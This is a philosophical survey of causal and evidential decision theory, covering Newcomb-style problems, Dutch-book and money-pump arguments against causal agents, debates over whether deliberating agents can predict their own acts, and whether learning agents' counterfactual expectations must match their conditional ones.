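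If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, Schwarz accepts that the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He finds it intuitively better to decline the boxes, though he could also understand the view that rationality gives no advice here. His rule does not support declining, so he would need a further principle. He also discusses a version of Death in Damascus in which Death foresees straight choices 60% of the time and the outcome of indecision every time. Neither city is ratifiable, although picking one has some appeal because it gives the man a 40% chance of survival. Schwarz is unsure what to say about such cases.

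Looking for stable choices does help against a similar scheme by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent can press a button or not. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and earns $1 if she did not. Afterwards the agent can take a bet that pays 50 cents if her prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. The agent trusts the predictor, so it will take the bet. If it pressed the button, it loses 50 cents overall, whatever she predicted. Yet CDT seems to recommend pressing if the agent is more than 50% confident that she expected it to press.

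Schwarz replies that the agent's confidence should change as it deliberates. If it decides to leave the button alone, it expects to gain 50 cents and has no reason to change its mind. He is inclined to require the best of the stable choices, which here is leaving the button alone.

This requirement brings CDT closer to EDT. Suppose the agent starts 70% confident that the predictor expected it to press, and assumes it will take the bet either way. Pressing is then worth −$0.50 and not pressing −$0.90. If the agent deliberates in the way Solomon describes, it becomes increasingly certain that it will press, and loses 50 cents. To choose the better stable act, it must compare what it would expect after deciding on each one, which for a definite act is the conditional expectation. The requirement still leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because no other choice is stable.

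### Tossing a coin

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that orthodox CDT never requires the buyer to toss a coin, which a causal theorist might suggest he can always do. In causal terms, tossing a coin between two boxes cannot be better than buying the one that looks more valuable. If the boxes looked equally good, a causal buyer might toss a coin, but he might instead choose alphabetically. The seller could also break the tie by putting an extra cent in B1.

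The same indifference appears when the man in Damascus can choose a city by tossing a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously toss it, and should even be willing to pay to do so. But once the man thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, CDT values tossing the coin and going to either city equally. Solomon defends this indifference by arguing that the coin raises the man's chance of survival from 0 to 50% if Death is waiting in the city he would otherwise choose, but lowers it from 100% to 50% if Death is in the other city. This reply gives the second case as much weight as the first, even though the man is certain that the second will not occur, since Death's book is never wrong.

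Some causal agents might always toss a coin when their options are tied. To exploit them, the seller could watch the buyer and empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin. Tossing would then cause him to lose his dollar, so CDT would advise against it, and he would be back in the original scenario. Exploiting him is harder if she can only predict the toss and leave the boxes empty beforehand, because a buyer who thought she had predicted a toss would expect both boxes to be empty and might decline to buy.

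One could object that a fair predictor should respond only to what an agent does, not to how it decides. Suppose the seller may use only samples from the buyer's mixed strategy. The buyer's expected payoffs then vary continuously with the strategy's probabilities, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one ratifiable mixed strategy. If the buyer can carry it out, he expects at least to break even, because he can always decline.

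This still leaves agents that cannot randomize. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with its source code can run it to predict its choice. People are also somewhat predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors bot that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Suppose a stranger pays you $6 when you win a round and takes $5 when you lose. If he wins 40% of the rounds and you win 30%, you lose 20 cents a round on average. But whatever you believe about his next move, the causal expected values of rock, paper and scissors add up to $1, so at least one of them looks worth 33 cents or more.

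### Refusing to settle on a probability

The proof that one box looks worth buying assumes that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal buyer who instead uses a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. If he thinks the chance of money in each box could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, each box has a worst-case value of 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better under every probability in his range.

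He has some reason to use a range of probabilities, because the scenario specifies how likely a box is to be full if he buys it, but not how likely it is to be full regardless of what he does. But he declines to buy only if the lowest probability for each box is below 1/3, which requires him to be very unsure. With a range of 40% to 60%, each box is worth at least 20 cents, and he buys one.

He must also give up the principle that one should always accept at least one of two complementary bets. Buying B1 and buying B2 are roughly complementary, since whenever one box is empty the other is full. Someone with a single probability for each prediction can't consistently reject both at these prices. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard imprecise probabilities as one of the more promising ways to keep two-boxing, but also as a substantial change to CDT.

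Solomon suggests risk aversion as a defence in a related problem, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater. The agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, she puts the $100 in the other. If she expects it to take the envelope, she puts $50 in each box. Under CDT, at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Spencer then gives the agent a choice between $35 and facing the Frustrater. A causal agent takes the $35 because it expects that it would choose a box and get little, even though it could have faced the Frustrater and taken the $40 envelope.

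Solomon's agent gives less weight to better outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of getting at least a certain amount. If it is 50% confident that the predictor expects it to take the envelope, and 25% confident for each box that the predictor expects it to take that box, it values each box at $31.25 and prefers the envelope. If it deliberates step by step and the predictor is right 90% of the time, it ends up about 85% likely to take the envelope.

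The same degree of risk aversion protects the buyer much less from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. A box with a 50% chance of being full is now worth −1 + 3 × 0.5² = −$0.25, so at first the buyer prefers to decline. But as he becomes more confident that he will decline, he also becomes more confident that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes. If her mistakes are divided equally between the other two predictions, he ends his deliberation with only about a 5% chance of declining. Solomon himself says that risk aversion can't explain every problem of this kind, and it makes no difference in Death in Damascus, where both cities carry the same risk. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to defend both taking the envelope and two-boxing.

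### Accepting the loss

Causal theorists can also accept these losses and deny that they show irrationality. For the scheme with the 20-cent payment, they might argue that an agent evaluates its choices differently at different times. Before the predictor examines it, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but afterwards it takes both boxes. An agent that follows EDT can have similar conflicts when it learns what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent's view changes in these cases because, between the two choices, it loses its influence over the prediction or learns something that makes its act no longer evidence about the boxes. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller already made her prediction on Sunday.

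A causal buyer could avoid paying the 20 cents by following on Tuesday the plan that he would have committed to on Monday. That plan would be to buy nothing, which is better than paying to cancel the sale, so he would reject Monday's offer. This rule does not help if Tuesday's choice is the only one, and it can make irrelevant choices matter. Suppose that an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one version of the rule, the agent should take one box because it would have committed to doing so on Thursday, but it would take both boxes if it had never faced the choice about the peppermint.

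Another defence is to blame the predictor for the loss. Schwarz does this for a problem from Gallow in which a causal agent chooses one of three boxes and then pays $60 to exchange it for the next. The predictor knows whether the agent will make the exchange. If she expects it to keep its box, she puts $0 in that box and $100 in the next. If she expects an exchange, she puts −$100 in the first box and $0 in the next. The causal agent loses $60, but would have lost $100 by keeping its box. An evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even, but only because the predictor gave it a better box. Schwarz considers this unfair to causal agents in much the same way as Newcomb's problem is.

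The seller also treats evidential buyers better, since an EDT buyer who declines usually leaves behind two full boxes. But a causal buyer can't claim, as a two-boxer can, that he did as well as possible with what the predictor gave him, because three times out of four he pays a dollar for an empty box when he could have kept the dollar or bought the other box, which contains $3.

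## A betting argument that the two expectations must match

The schemes described so far take money from causal agents only in specially constructed problems. After his bet on escaping Death, Demski asked in *When is CDT Dutch bookable* what a general theorem would have to assume. He later developed a more general argument, published in 2020, that applies to any decision problem in which some act has a nonzero probability and its causal and conditional expectations differ. By adding two offers to such a problem, a bookmaker can make CDT recommend a certain loss.

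Demski again uses "CDT" for any theory that rates acts by counterfactual suppositions. He presents the argument as a formal version of Christiano's case for EDT.

### The bet and the sale

Just before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it a bet on an act a whose two expectations differ. The bet is void unless the agent takes a. If edt(a) is higher than cdt(a), the bookmaker pays the agent U − cdt(a), the amount by which its utility exceeds the causal expectation. If edt(a) is lower, the bookmaker pays cdt(a) − U. If the amount is negative, the agent pays the bookmaker. The agent is therefore betting that its utility will differ from cdt(a) in the direction of edt(a).

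The agent isn't choosing an act yet, so it values the bet using its ordinary beliefs. If it takes a, it expects a utility of edt(a). The bet is therefore worth

P(A=a) × |edt(a) − cdt(a)|.

The bookmaker sets a price, 2d, below this amount, and the agent buys.

While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for d. The agent can now combine each act with keeping or selling the bet, and a causal agent compares these options by their causal expectations. If it supposes that it takes a, it expects a utility of cdt(a), so the bet is worth nothing to it. If it supposes that it takes another act, the bet is void and also worth nothing. Selling for d is therefore better than keeping the bet, so the agent sells. It has paid 2d and received d, so it loses d whichever act it takes.

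### The loss in Newcomb's problem

Take the agent from the first Newcomb example, which is 10% confident that it will take one box. Its causal expectation for one-boxing is $108,000 and its conditional expectation is $990,000. A bet on one-boxing pays it $892,000 if it takes one box and the box is full, and costs it $108,000 if it takes one box and the box is empty. If it one-boxes, it expects to gain

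0.99 × $892,000 − 0.01 × $108,000 = $882,000,

which is the gap between the two expectations. It is only 10% likely to one-box, so the bet is worth $88,200 beforehand. With d at $1,000, the agent gladly pays $2,000.

When the agent chooses, CDT uses a 10.8% chance that the box is full, whatever the agent does. On the supposition that it one-boxes, the bet is now worth

0.108 × $892,000 − 0.892 × $108,000 = $0.

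The table shows its four options, leaving out the $2,000 it has already paid.

| Option | Payoff if the box is full | Payoff if the box is empty | Causal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box and keep the bet | $1,892,000 | −$108,000 | $108,000 | $1,872,000 |
| One-box and sell it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $109,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-box and keep the bet | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $109,000 | $11,000 |
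| Two-box and sell it | $1,002,000 | $2,000 | $110,000 | $12,000 |

The causal agent takes both boxes and sells the bet. It ends up $1,000 poorer than if it had refused both offers, whether or not the box is full. An agent that follows EDT would also buy the bet, but it would then take one box and keep the bet, and the bookmaker would probably owe it $892,000.

A bet on two-boxing would work equally well for the bookmaker. If q is the agent's probability of one-boxing, a bet on either act is worth $980,000 × q × (1 − q) beforehand. That is $245,000 if the agent is evenly undecided, but only about $979 if q is one in a thousand. The bookmaker can take less money as the agent becomes more certain of what it will do. Demski points out that this matters if one judges agents by the standard for logical inductors, which allows small losses. A theory of agents with limited computing power might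 let them keep a large gap between the two expectations for an act they will almost certainly not take.

### What the argument assumes

Demski lists the conditions that the argument needs:

- The agent gives act a a nonzero probability just before it chooses. Otherwise edt(a) is undefined and the bet is worthless.
- The bets don't change the probabilities of the acts. The second offer splits two-boxing into two options, for example, but their probabilities must still add up to 0.9.
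- Buying the bet has no effect on the later choice or on anything else the agent cares about. An agent that thought the purchase would cause a disaster would simply refuse.

One reader doubted the last two conditions. Buying a bet on one-boxing gives the agent a new reason to one-box, so it might become more likely to do so and less willing to sell. The argument would then only limit how far the two expectations can differ, not show that they must be equal. Demski answered that the bookmaker can make the bet smaller. At a thousandth of the size, it pays $892 or costs $108, which can't outweigh the $1,000 in the transparent box. A small bet could still decide between two exactly tied acts. Demski admitted that his answer was not completely convincing, and that different laws of probability might apply to acts an agent can influence.

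To set the terms, the bookmaker needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), all of which the agent knows. It makes a profit without knowing which act the agent will choose.

The agent also cannot defend the sale as a justified change of mind, since, according to Demski, it makes no new observation between the two offers. Even if it did learn something, that would not justify the purchase. It can be sensible to buy a refundable train ticket and return it if your plans change, but not to buy one knowing that you will return it for half the price whatever happens.

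A causal agent that foresaw the sale might refuse to buy. The bookmaker can prevent this, as in Demski's earlier scheme, by making the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first. The second offer pays the agent $1,000 to take the other side of the bet, and a causal agent will accept because it values the bet at zero when it chooses. Beforehand, the agent foresees that it will accept and expects to lose $87,200 on average if it has not bought the first bet. If it buys the first bet for $2,000, the two bets cancel out and it loses only $1,000. It therefore buys, even though it would lose nothing by refusing both offers.

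### Acts that the agent takes without choosing them

Alex Mennen, a reader, objected that the argument's success depends on why the acts have nonzero probabilities. Suppose an agent always intends to take both boxes, but exploration makes it take one box 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees this with 99% reliability. The bet on one-boxing is then worth $9,702, and the agent pays $2,000 for it. The agent takes both boxes 99% of the time, and then it sells the bet and loses $1,000. The other 1% of the time, exploration overrides its choice before it can sell, and the bet it still holds is worth $970,200 on average. The agent expects to gain about $8,700, so this isn't a Dutch book.

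Mennen also considered an agent that can decide whether to sell even when it is exploring, and argued that it should keep the bet. In his view, cdt(one-box) is the value of one-boxing intentionally, so it is the wrong value to use when the agent one-boxes because its intention failed.

Demski replied that the bets can count against CDT even if they don't exploit this particular agent. CDT is supposed to apply to every agent, including one that explores. Under CDT, an agent that is about to take one box should sell its bet for $1,000, even though the bet will probably pay more than $900,000.

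An earlier objection illustrates the same difficulty. An agent must choose between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, so it always chooses left. It goes right only if a cosmic ray hits its circuits, which reduces its payoff by a further 1,000. The causal expectation of going right is then −10, while the conditional expectation is −1,010.

The objection was to Demski's earlier scheme, in which the agent takes a side bet together with the act. For a price of 1, the bookmaker might offer a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But going right with the bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. The agent now goes right on purpose, so going right is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray, and the bookmaker can't profit from the difference between the two expectations.

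The revised bet avoids this problem because its causal expectation is zero for every act, so it can't make the right path the best choice. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, as Demski did in his reply. The bet on going right pays about 1,000 if a ray hits, so it is worth about 0.001 beforehand. A causal agent would buy it for slightly less and then sell it back when choosing to go left. But if a ray hits, the agent may go right while still holding the bet and collect 1,000, as in Mennen's example.

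Another reader suggested that CDT should treat the output of the agent's decision procedure as the act, and whatever interferes with it afterwards as part of the environment. The act would then be "try to go left". On that supposition the bet is still worth 0.001, so the agent has no reason to sell it cheaply. This repair works for acts that result from malfunctions or forced exploration, but it doesn't help an agent that is unsure which output its procedure will produce.

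Mennen also gave an example for agents that are unsure what they will do because they expect to learn something first. Suppose you will hear an accurate weather forecast before deciding whether to have a picnic. A picnic is worth 10 in sunshine and −10 in rain, which are equally likely, and staying at home is worth 1. Before the forecast, cdt(picnic) is 0. But you will have the picnic only if the forecast is good, so edt(picnic) is 10. The bookmaker's bet pays you U if you have the picnic, and it is worth 5 to you. You buy it for 2. If the forecast is good, the causal expectation of the picnic rises to 10, so the bet is worth 10 and you keep it. You sell only if the forecast is bad, so you are not certain to lose money.

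The bookmaker could write the bet in terms of the causal expectation you will have after the forecast. Mennen pointed out that you wouldn't buy this bet, because it could be worth something only if you took an act you considered worse than another.

Deliberation might also change the causal expectations between the two offers, but this doesn't help the causal agent in Newcomb's problem. As it becomes surer that it will take both boxes, it thinks the opaque box is less likely to be full. By the time it is nearly certain, it values the bet at −$98,000 on the supposition that it one-boxes, so it is even more willing to sell. It would want to keep the bet only if deliberation had made it much more confident of one-boxing, but CDT's steady preference for both boxes makes it less confident.

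Demski's main reply was that agents can be unsure of their acts until the last moment even when no further information is coming. One example is an agent that uses a logical inductor, and he thinks the two expectations will converge for such agents. If a program could efficiently list a series of choices on which the expectations did not converge, while the act's probability stayed above some fixed level, a bookmaker could win unlimited money from the agent.

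### Choosing, believing and planning

Another response is that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs. On this view, the agent in Newcomb's problem never believes that it will receive $108,000 if it takes one box. It uses that figure only to compare its options, so it shouldn't bet on the figure.

But the agent relies on its ordinary beliefs when it buys the bet, as the objection requires, and the sale is one of the options it is choosing between, so if CDT governs the choice, it governs the sale too. Applying CDT to the purchase as well, since that is also a choice, as a causalist might argue, would leave the price unchanged. The agent doesn't think buying the bet will influence its later act or what is in the box, so the causal expectation of the purchase is still $88,200 minus the price.

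Causalists could also use the earlier defence that agents following either theory can evaluate their choices differently at different times. Philosophers call this dynamic inconsistency.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* makes this response harder to defend. Two-boxers rely on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. The agent knows that buying and then selling the bet leaves them $1,000 worse off than refusing both offers. A causalist who accepts the principle for single acts therefore needs a reason to reject the one for sequences.

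Demski also argues that EDT is dynamically consistent whenever payoffs depend only on the acts an agent actually takes. The possible sequences of observations and acts form a branching tree. If the payoff on each branch depends only on what happens along it, an act in one branch doesn't affect the payoffs in the others. Beforehand, the agent values a later act at the expected utility it will assign to that act when the time comes, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. Multiplying by this probability doesn't change which act is best, so the agent's earlier and later preferences agree. This argument covers the standard Newcomb's problem but not problems where payoffs depend on the agent's whole policy.

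A causalist can define consistency in terms of interventions. Before choosing, the agent wouldn't want to intervene on its later act alone to make itself take one box, because the intervention wouldn't change the forecast. CDT is therefore consistent in Newcomb's problem by this definition. Demski thinks the definition misses something, since the same agent would be glad to commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examined it. The bets produce a conflict even under the causalist's definition. After buying the bet, and while it still thinks it might one-box, the agent would want to stop its later self from selling the bet for $1,000, because it now values the bet at $88,200.

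### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

In the argument, just before the agent chooses, it assigns a probability to taking one box. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that agents should assign probabilities to the acts they are deliberating about, a view Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) imagines that you prefer act a to act b and are offered a bet that pays $100 if you do a. You can accept the bet and then do a, so Levi argues that you should be willing to pay any price up to $100. If the odds you accept measure your confidence, you must be certain that you will do a. But Levi holds that an act is an option for you only if you regard it as a serious possibility that you will do it, so b was never an option. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so your only options would be the acts you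 consider best, and decision theory would have nothing to rule out.

To avoid this result, Levi concludes that you should not assign probabilities to your options while you deliberate. He doesn't claim that doing so is incoherent. You could have such probabilities without betting on them or using them to calculate expected values, but then they would be useless for making the decision.

His example raises a problem for any Dutch book about an agent's own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that such arguments assume an agent's degrees of belief are tied to the odds at which it will bet. But a causal agent that is 90% confident it will take both boxes would pay nearly $100, rather than $90, for a bet that pays $100 if it does.

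Rabinowicz (2002) concludes in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* that these arguments don't rule out self-prediction. He accepts that your odds don't reveal your probability of an event when the offer of a bet changes that probability. But he holds that you may still have a probability, much as a cup of tea has a temperature even if your only thermometer would cool it. Levi answers that the odds have no meaning outside the situation in which someone offers the bet. While you are choosing between acts, a bet on one of them is just an extra reward for it, though you may predict your act like any other event when you aren't choosing.

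The causal theorist James Joyce goes further than Rabinowicz and argues that agents need these probabilities in order to deliberate. Liu and Price (2019) describe his model in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. As the agent compares its acts, it becomes more confident that it will decide on the better one, until it is certain and has thereby decided. Its beliefs about the decision are self-fulfilling, so they provide their own evidence. Joyce agrees with Levi that it is a mistake to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". He also says that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

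For this reason, Liu and Price think the dispute is largely about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, while Frank Ramsey and Levi do not. But all three agree that a deliberating agent finds out what it will do by working out what to do, not by studying its past behaviour. Liu and Price compare this to answering whether you believe it is raining, which you do by thinking about the weather rather than examining your mind. A phone could estimate from your past behaviour that you are 70% likely to go out, but whether that counts as your own probability depends on what we mean by "you".

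Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects Levi's view, partly because the missing probabilities would spread to other events. If his wife will worry if and only if he goes on holiday to Iraq, then on Levi's view he can't assign a probability to her worrying either until he has decided whether to go. He also finds it odd that onlookers could predict his choice when he could not, although he knows more about himself than they do.

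Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common whenever someone is revising a belief. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and nobody can yet say what the new figure will be. They think an agent that is still deciding how to act is in a similar position.

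One argument for Ramsey's view that a present choice is never evidence about the past uses the example of a gambling addict. If she has given in to temptation many times before, that is evidence that she will gamble again, but it gives her no reason to do so. Schwarz replies that a fact about the past can be evidence about what you will do without being a reason to do it. He adds that "What will I do?" and "What should I do?" have the same answer only at the end of deliberation, and only for someone who believes she is rational.

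An agent can also predict itself imperfectly. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares self-prediction with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can do this correctly for every program. With such problems of self-reference, we usually have to deny either that the prediction is possible or that the agent can defy it. Agents that use a logical inductor can defy any confident prediction they make about their own acts, but they still assign probabilities to those acts.

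The bookmaker may not need to settle this dispute. Levi's ban covers only the acts an agent is currently deliberating about, and Ramsey allowed that a person can predict her own later act by thinking of her future self as someone else. The bookmaker can therefore sell the bet before deliberation starts. But the missing probabilities then cause a problem in the second step. An agent that has no probability for one-boxing has none for a full box either, because the predictor's reliability links the two, so it can't calculate that the bet is worth nothing. As the table shows, one-boxing and keeping the bet pays $1,892,000 if the box is full, so the agent can't dismiss this option without knowing how likely a full box is.

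The smaller bet avoids this problem. Suppose the bookmaker shrinks the bet to a thousandth of its original size, sells it for $2, and offers to buy it back for $1. Taking both boxes and selling the bet pays $1,001,001 if the box is full and $1,001 if it is empty. Taking one box and keeping the bet pays $1,000,892 if the box is full and loses $108 if it is empty. The first option is better either way, as in the usual argument for two-boxing, so a causal agent chooses it without using any probabilities and loses $1 on the bet. In a problem like Death in Damascus, neither act is better in both cases, so denying that the agent has these probabilities could still block the argument that it sells the bet.

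Levi's view would be a poor defence for causalists in any case, because he thinks it undermines CDT as well as Jeffrey's version of EDT where the two conflict. The theories he accepts rate each act by the probabilities of its consequences given that act, without assigning a probability to the act itself. If the problem specifies how reliable the forecast is given each act, as it does here, such a theory values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, just as EDT does.

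### A constraint on counterfactuals

Demski thinks the argument shows only that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations for acts that it might take, not that EDT is better than CDT. Like the bets that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the argument gives a causal agent a reason to change something, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should take one box or two.

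The same bets work against some theories that recommend one-boxing. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats the agent's act and the forecast as results of one computation, so an agent following it might value one-boxing at $990,000 even when the predictor is less than perfect. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will choose, the act provides no evidence about the box. With a 10.8% chance of a full box, edt(one-box) is then only $108,000. The bookmaker offers a bet that pays $990,000 − U if the agent takes one box. An agent that is 10% likely to one-box values this bet at $88,200 beforehand and at nothing while choosing, and loses $1,000 as before. Demski concludes that timeless decision theory must either recommend two-boxing against such a predictor or leave agents who follow it exposed to this loss.

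The constraint is much weaker for an agent that is certain to take both boxes. It then requires only that supposing what the agent already knows should change nothing, which a causalist can accept. It does not restrict the value of one-boxing, which the two theories disagree about.

Demski gives two reasons why the argument still matters. The first is that most realistic agents are not certain what they will do. The second is that philosophers generally treat CDT as a standard for all agents, including those that don't follow it. Causalists rely on this when they use the smoking lesion against EDT, since an agent that followed either theory might never be in that situation. If CDT's advice is bad for an agent that is unsure of its act, causalists can't dismiss the example just because a perfect follower of CDT would have been sure.

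For acts of probability zero, Demski offers a weaker version of the argument. Suppose an agent is certain to two-box, and we use the predictor's record to set edt(one-box) at $990,000. A bookmaker pays the agent $1 to accept a bet that applies only if it takes one box. The bet pays $500,000 if the box is full and costs $500,000 if it is empty. The agent accepts because it is certain that the bet will be void. Under CDT, the box has only a 1% chance of being full, so the bet is worth −$490,000 if the agent one-boxes. CDT therefore ranks "take one box and pay $2 to cancel the bet" above "take one box and keep the bet", although paying to cancel guarantees an overall loss of $1 from the two transactions. The agent actually takes both boxes and keeps the $1, so it loses nothing. Demski thinks this ranking counts against CDT but does not consider it a Dutch book.

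CDT also has the advantage that it can rate acts whose conditional expectations don't exist. Demski thinks another problem, Troll Bridge, is a strong reason to prefer a CDT whose expectations match the conditional ones to EDT. He calls the equality almost the most boring possible answer to the question of how counterfactuals work. The equality determines what an agent should expect from each act, but not whether the agent should choose by comparing single acts.

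## Acts that are rarely or never taken

In the betting argument, an agent loses less money as the act becomes less likely, and none once the act's probability reaches zero. Demski has another argument, based on experience instead of bets. An agent that repeatedly faces similar choices can compare what it expected from an act with what it got, and it should change its expectations if the two keep differing. But it gets no such feedback about acts it doesn't take, and CDT and EDT disagree mostly about those.

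### Expectations that experience could correct

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski starts from the requirement that true suppositions lead to true conclusions. If an agent takes an act, its counterfactual about that act should give the actual consequences. A learning agent can't always meet this requirement, so he proposes a weaker one: "you should not be able to systematically correct your counterfactuals". He models this on the logical induction criterion.

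His example is the heads-or-tails game described earlier (a version of matching pennies), in which the agent always gets 0 but believes that the other call would have paid 1. If p is its probability of calling heads, then before it calls

cdt(heads) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

cdt(tails) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The agent prefers whichever call it is less likely to make, so p settles near 1/2, and so do both causal expectations. Both conditional expectations are 0, which is the agent's actual payoff in every round.

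The same belief explains why the causal agent turns down a sure 1/4 to keep playing. As long as it thinks that exactly one of the two calls would win, their causal expectations add up to 1, so at least one call looks worth 1/2 or more. An EDT agent would take the 1/4. (The post has the EDT agent playing on at this point, apparently by mistake.)

Few causal theorists would accept these counterfactuals. The call comes first and influences the other player's move, so an ordinary causal graph gives both calls an expectation of 0. The example therefore counts against theories that allow almost any counterfactuals. It is a problem for ordinary CDT only if the other player predicts the call instead of seeing it, which makes the game a version of Death in Damascus. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher whose results Demski builds on, regards such games as unfair because the agent cannot win however it calls.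 Demski replies that the agent could at least learn to expect 0.

### A view that experience leaves alone

Demski later found that experience may not make an agent follow his principle. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he imagines a logical inductor with shares in statements such as "if I took one box, I would get 10". The only rule connecting these shares with reality is that when the agent takes an act, the counterfactual about that act must agree with what happens.

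The agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Most of the money in the market is bet on the physical view, on which one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box. A rival trader bets that the forecast always matches the act, which would make one-boxing worth 10 and two-boxing worth 1.

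If the agent is almost sure to take both boxes, both views value two-boxing at about 1, and the result gives the market little information. But if p is 1/2, the physical view values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6, and the rival will be right about whichever act the agent takes. The rival buys a share in the payoff of one-boxing for 5 and sells a share in the payoff of two-boxing for 6.

| What the agent does | Final value of the one-boxing share | Final value of the two-boxing share | Rival's profit |
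|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 11 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 0 | 1 | −5 + 5 = 0 |

When the agent takes one box and finds 10, the market infers that two-boxing would have paid 11. The rival's gain on the act taken and its loss on the other act cancel out. Staking more on one act doesn't help on average either, provided p matches how often the agent takes one box. If the bets were conditional, the market would refund the bet on the act not taken, and the rival would gain 5 on every such round.

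Demski considers this failure to learn pathological, though he leaves open whether a cleverer trader could profit. Eisenstat once defended it on the grounds that an agent might suspect the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and no experiment could refute that. A causal theorist has a simpler defence: a full box really would have paid 11. So a causal theorist can reject Demski's principle without contradicting anything the agent observes.

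### Agents that don't envy other agents

Demski thinks a stronger argument may come from research on whether an agent would endorse its own way of choosing. Eisenstat proved a theorem about agents that use a logical inductor and make a long series of choices. Its main assumption is that, in the long run, what the agent expects from its own way of choosing becomes equal to what it expects from the particular act it selects.

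The argument assumes that choosing in its own way is worth as much to the agent as the act it selects, which is the act with the highest expectation. Choosing in its own way is then worth at least as much as any other act, so the agent has no reason to envy another agent's choices. This assumption fails in matching pennies, where the agent expects 0 from choosing in its own way but 1/2 from calling heads. It would therefore hand the choice to a machine that always calls heads, even though the machine would also get 0.

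An agent that can predict its act satisfies the assumption automatically, but prediction is sometimes impossible, for instance when someone pays the agent less the more strongly it expected the act it takes. Equality of expectations works in those cases too. An agent can be unsure of its act only if the leading acts have nearly equal causal expectations, since otherwise it could work out which one it will choose. If two acts both have causal and conditional expectations of 5, the agent expects 5 from choosing in its own way.

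Equality is sufficient here but not necessary. If the agent is equally likely to take either of two acts whose conditional expectations are 4 and 6, it still expects 5 overall. Demski finds such a coincidence odd but has no strong argument against it.

Eisenstat's theorem also doesn't show that an agent would leave its own program unchanged. The agent might prefer what another agent would do in situations that never arise, and rewrite itself for that reason. Alex Appel has a result about self-modification that uses a similar assumption, but Demski describes it as very preliminary.

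### Trying things out

All of these arguments apply only to acts that the agent keeps taking. Demski calls this a major caveat, because two agents can both predict the results of their own acts correctly and still act differently forever. One could suppose that the agent takes every act with at least some small probability, and define CDT's advice as the limit of its recommendations as that probability approaches zero. Game theorists do the same when they assume that players sometimes choose an act by mistake. Demski admits that one would still have to justify defining CDT this way.

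In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Appel describes an agent that enforces the equality only where it can test it. The agent considers several hypotheses about how its acts lead to payoffs. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. An agent that plays against its own copy might use a hypothesis on which the other driver chooses independently, which makes driving straight look best. It would then crash into its copy some of the time. Appel's agent calculates for each hypothesis

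P(the agent uses it) × |causal expectation − conditional expectation|

and rejects the hypothesis if this product doesn't shrink to zero. Appel proves that, under several further conditions, the agent's average payoff per round falls short of what it would get by following the true hypothesis by an amount that goes to zero. But a hypothesis that the agent almost never uses passes the test whatever it implies, since the first factor is then close to zero.

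An agent has to try neglected acts to learn about them, and it may have good reason to. Suppose its usual act yields 5, and it thinks another act has a 10% chance of always yielding 8 and otherwise always yields 3. Trying the other act once yields 1.5 less on average. With 100 rounds to follow, a 10% chance of gaining 3 in each round is worth 30, so the agent should try the act for what it may learn, even without a rule that forces it to explore.

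Demski conjectures that all of an agent's causal expectations would match its conditional ones, even for acts it seldom takes, if the agent cares enough about the future and knows that no act does irreversible harm. Such an agent would find it worthwhile to experiment whenever the two kinds of expectation differed in a way that mattered. He has not proved this, and it can't hold for every causal agent, because in the repeated Newcomb problem an agent that holds the physical view sees nothing to learn from taking one box. The conjecture therefore needs extra constraints on counterfactuals as well as a safe environment.

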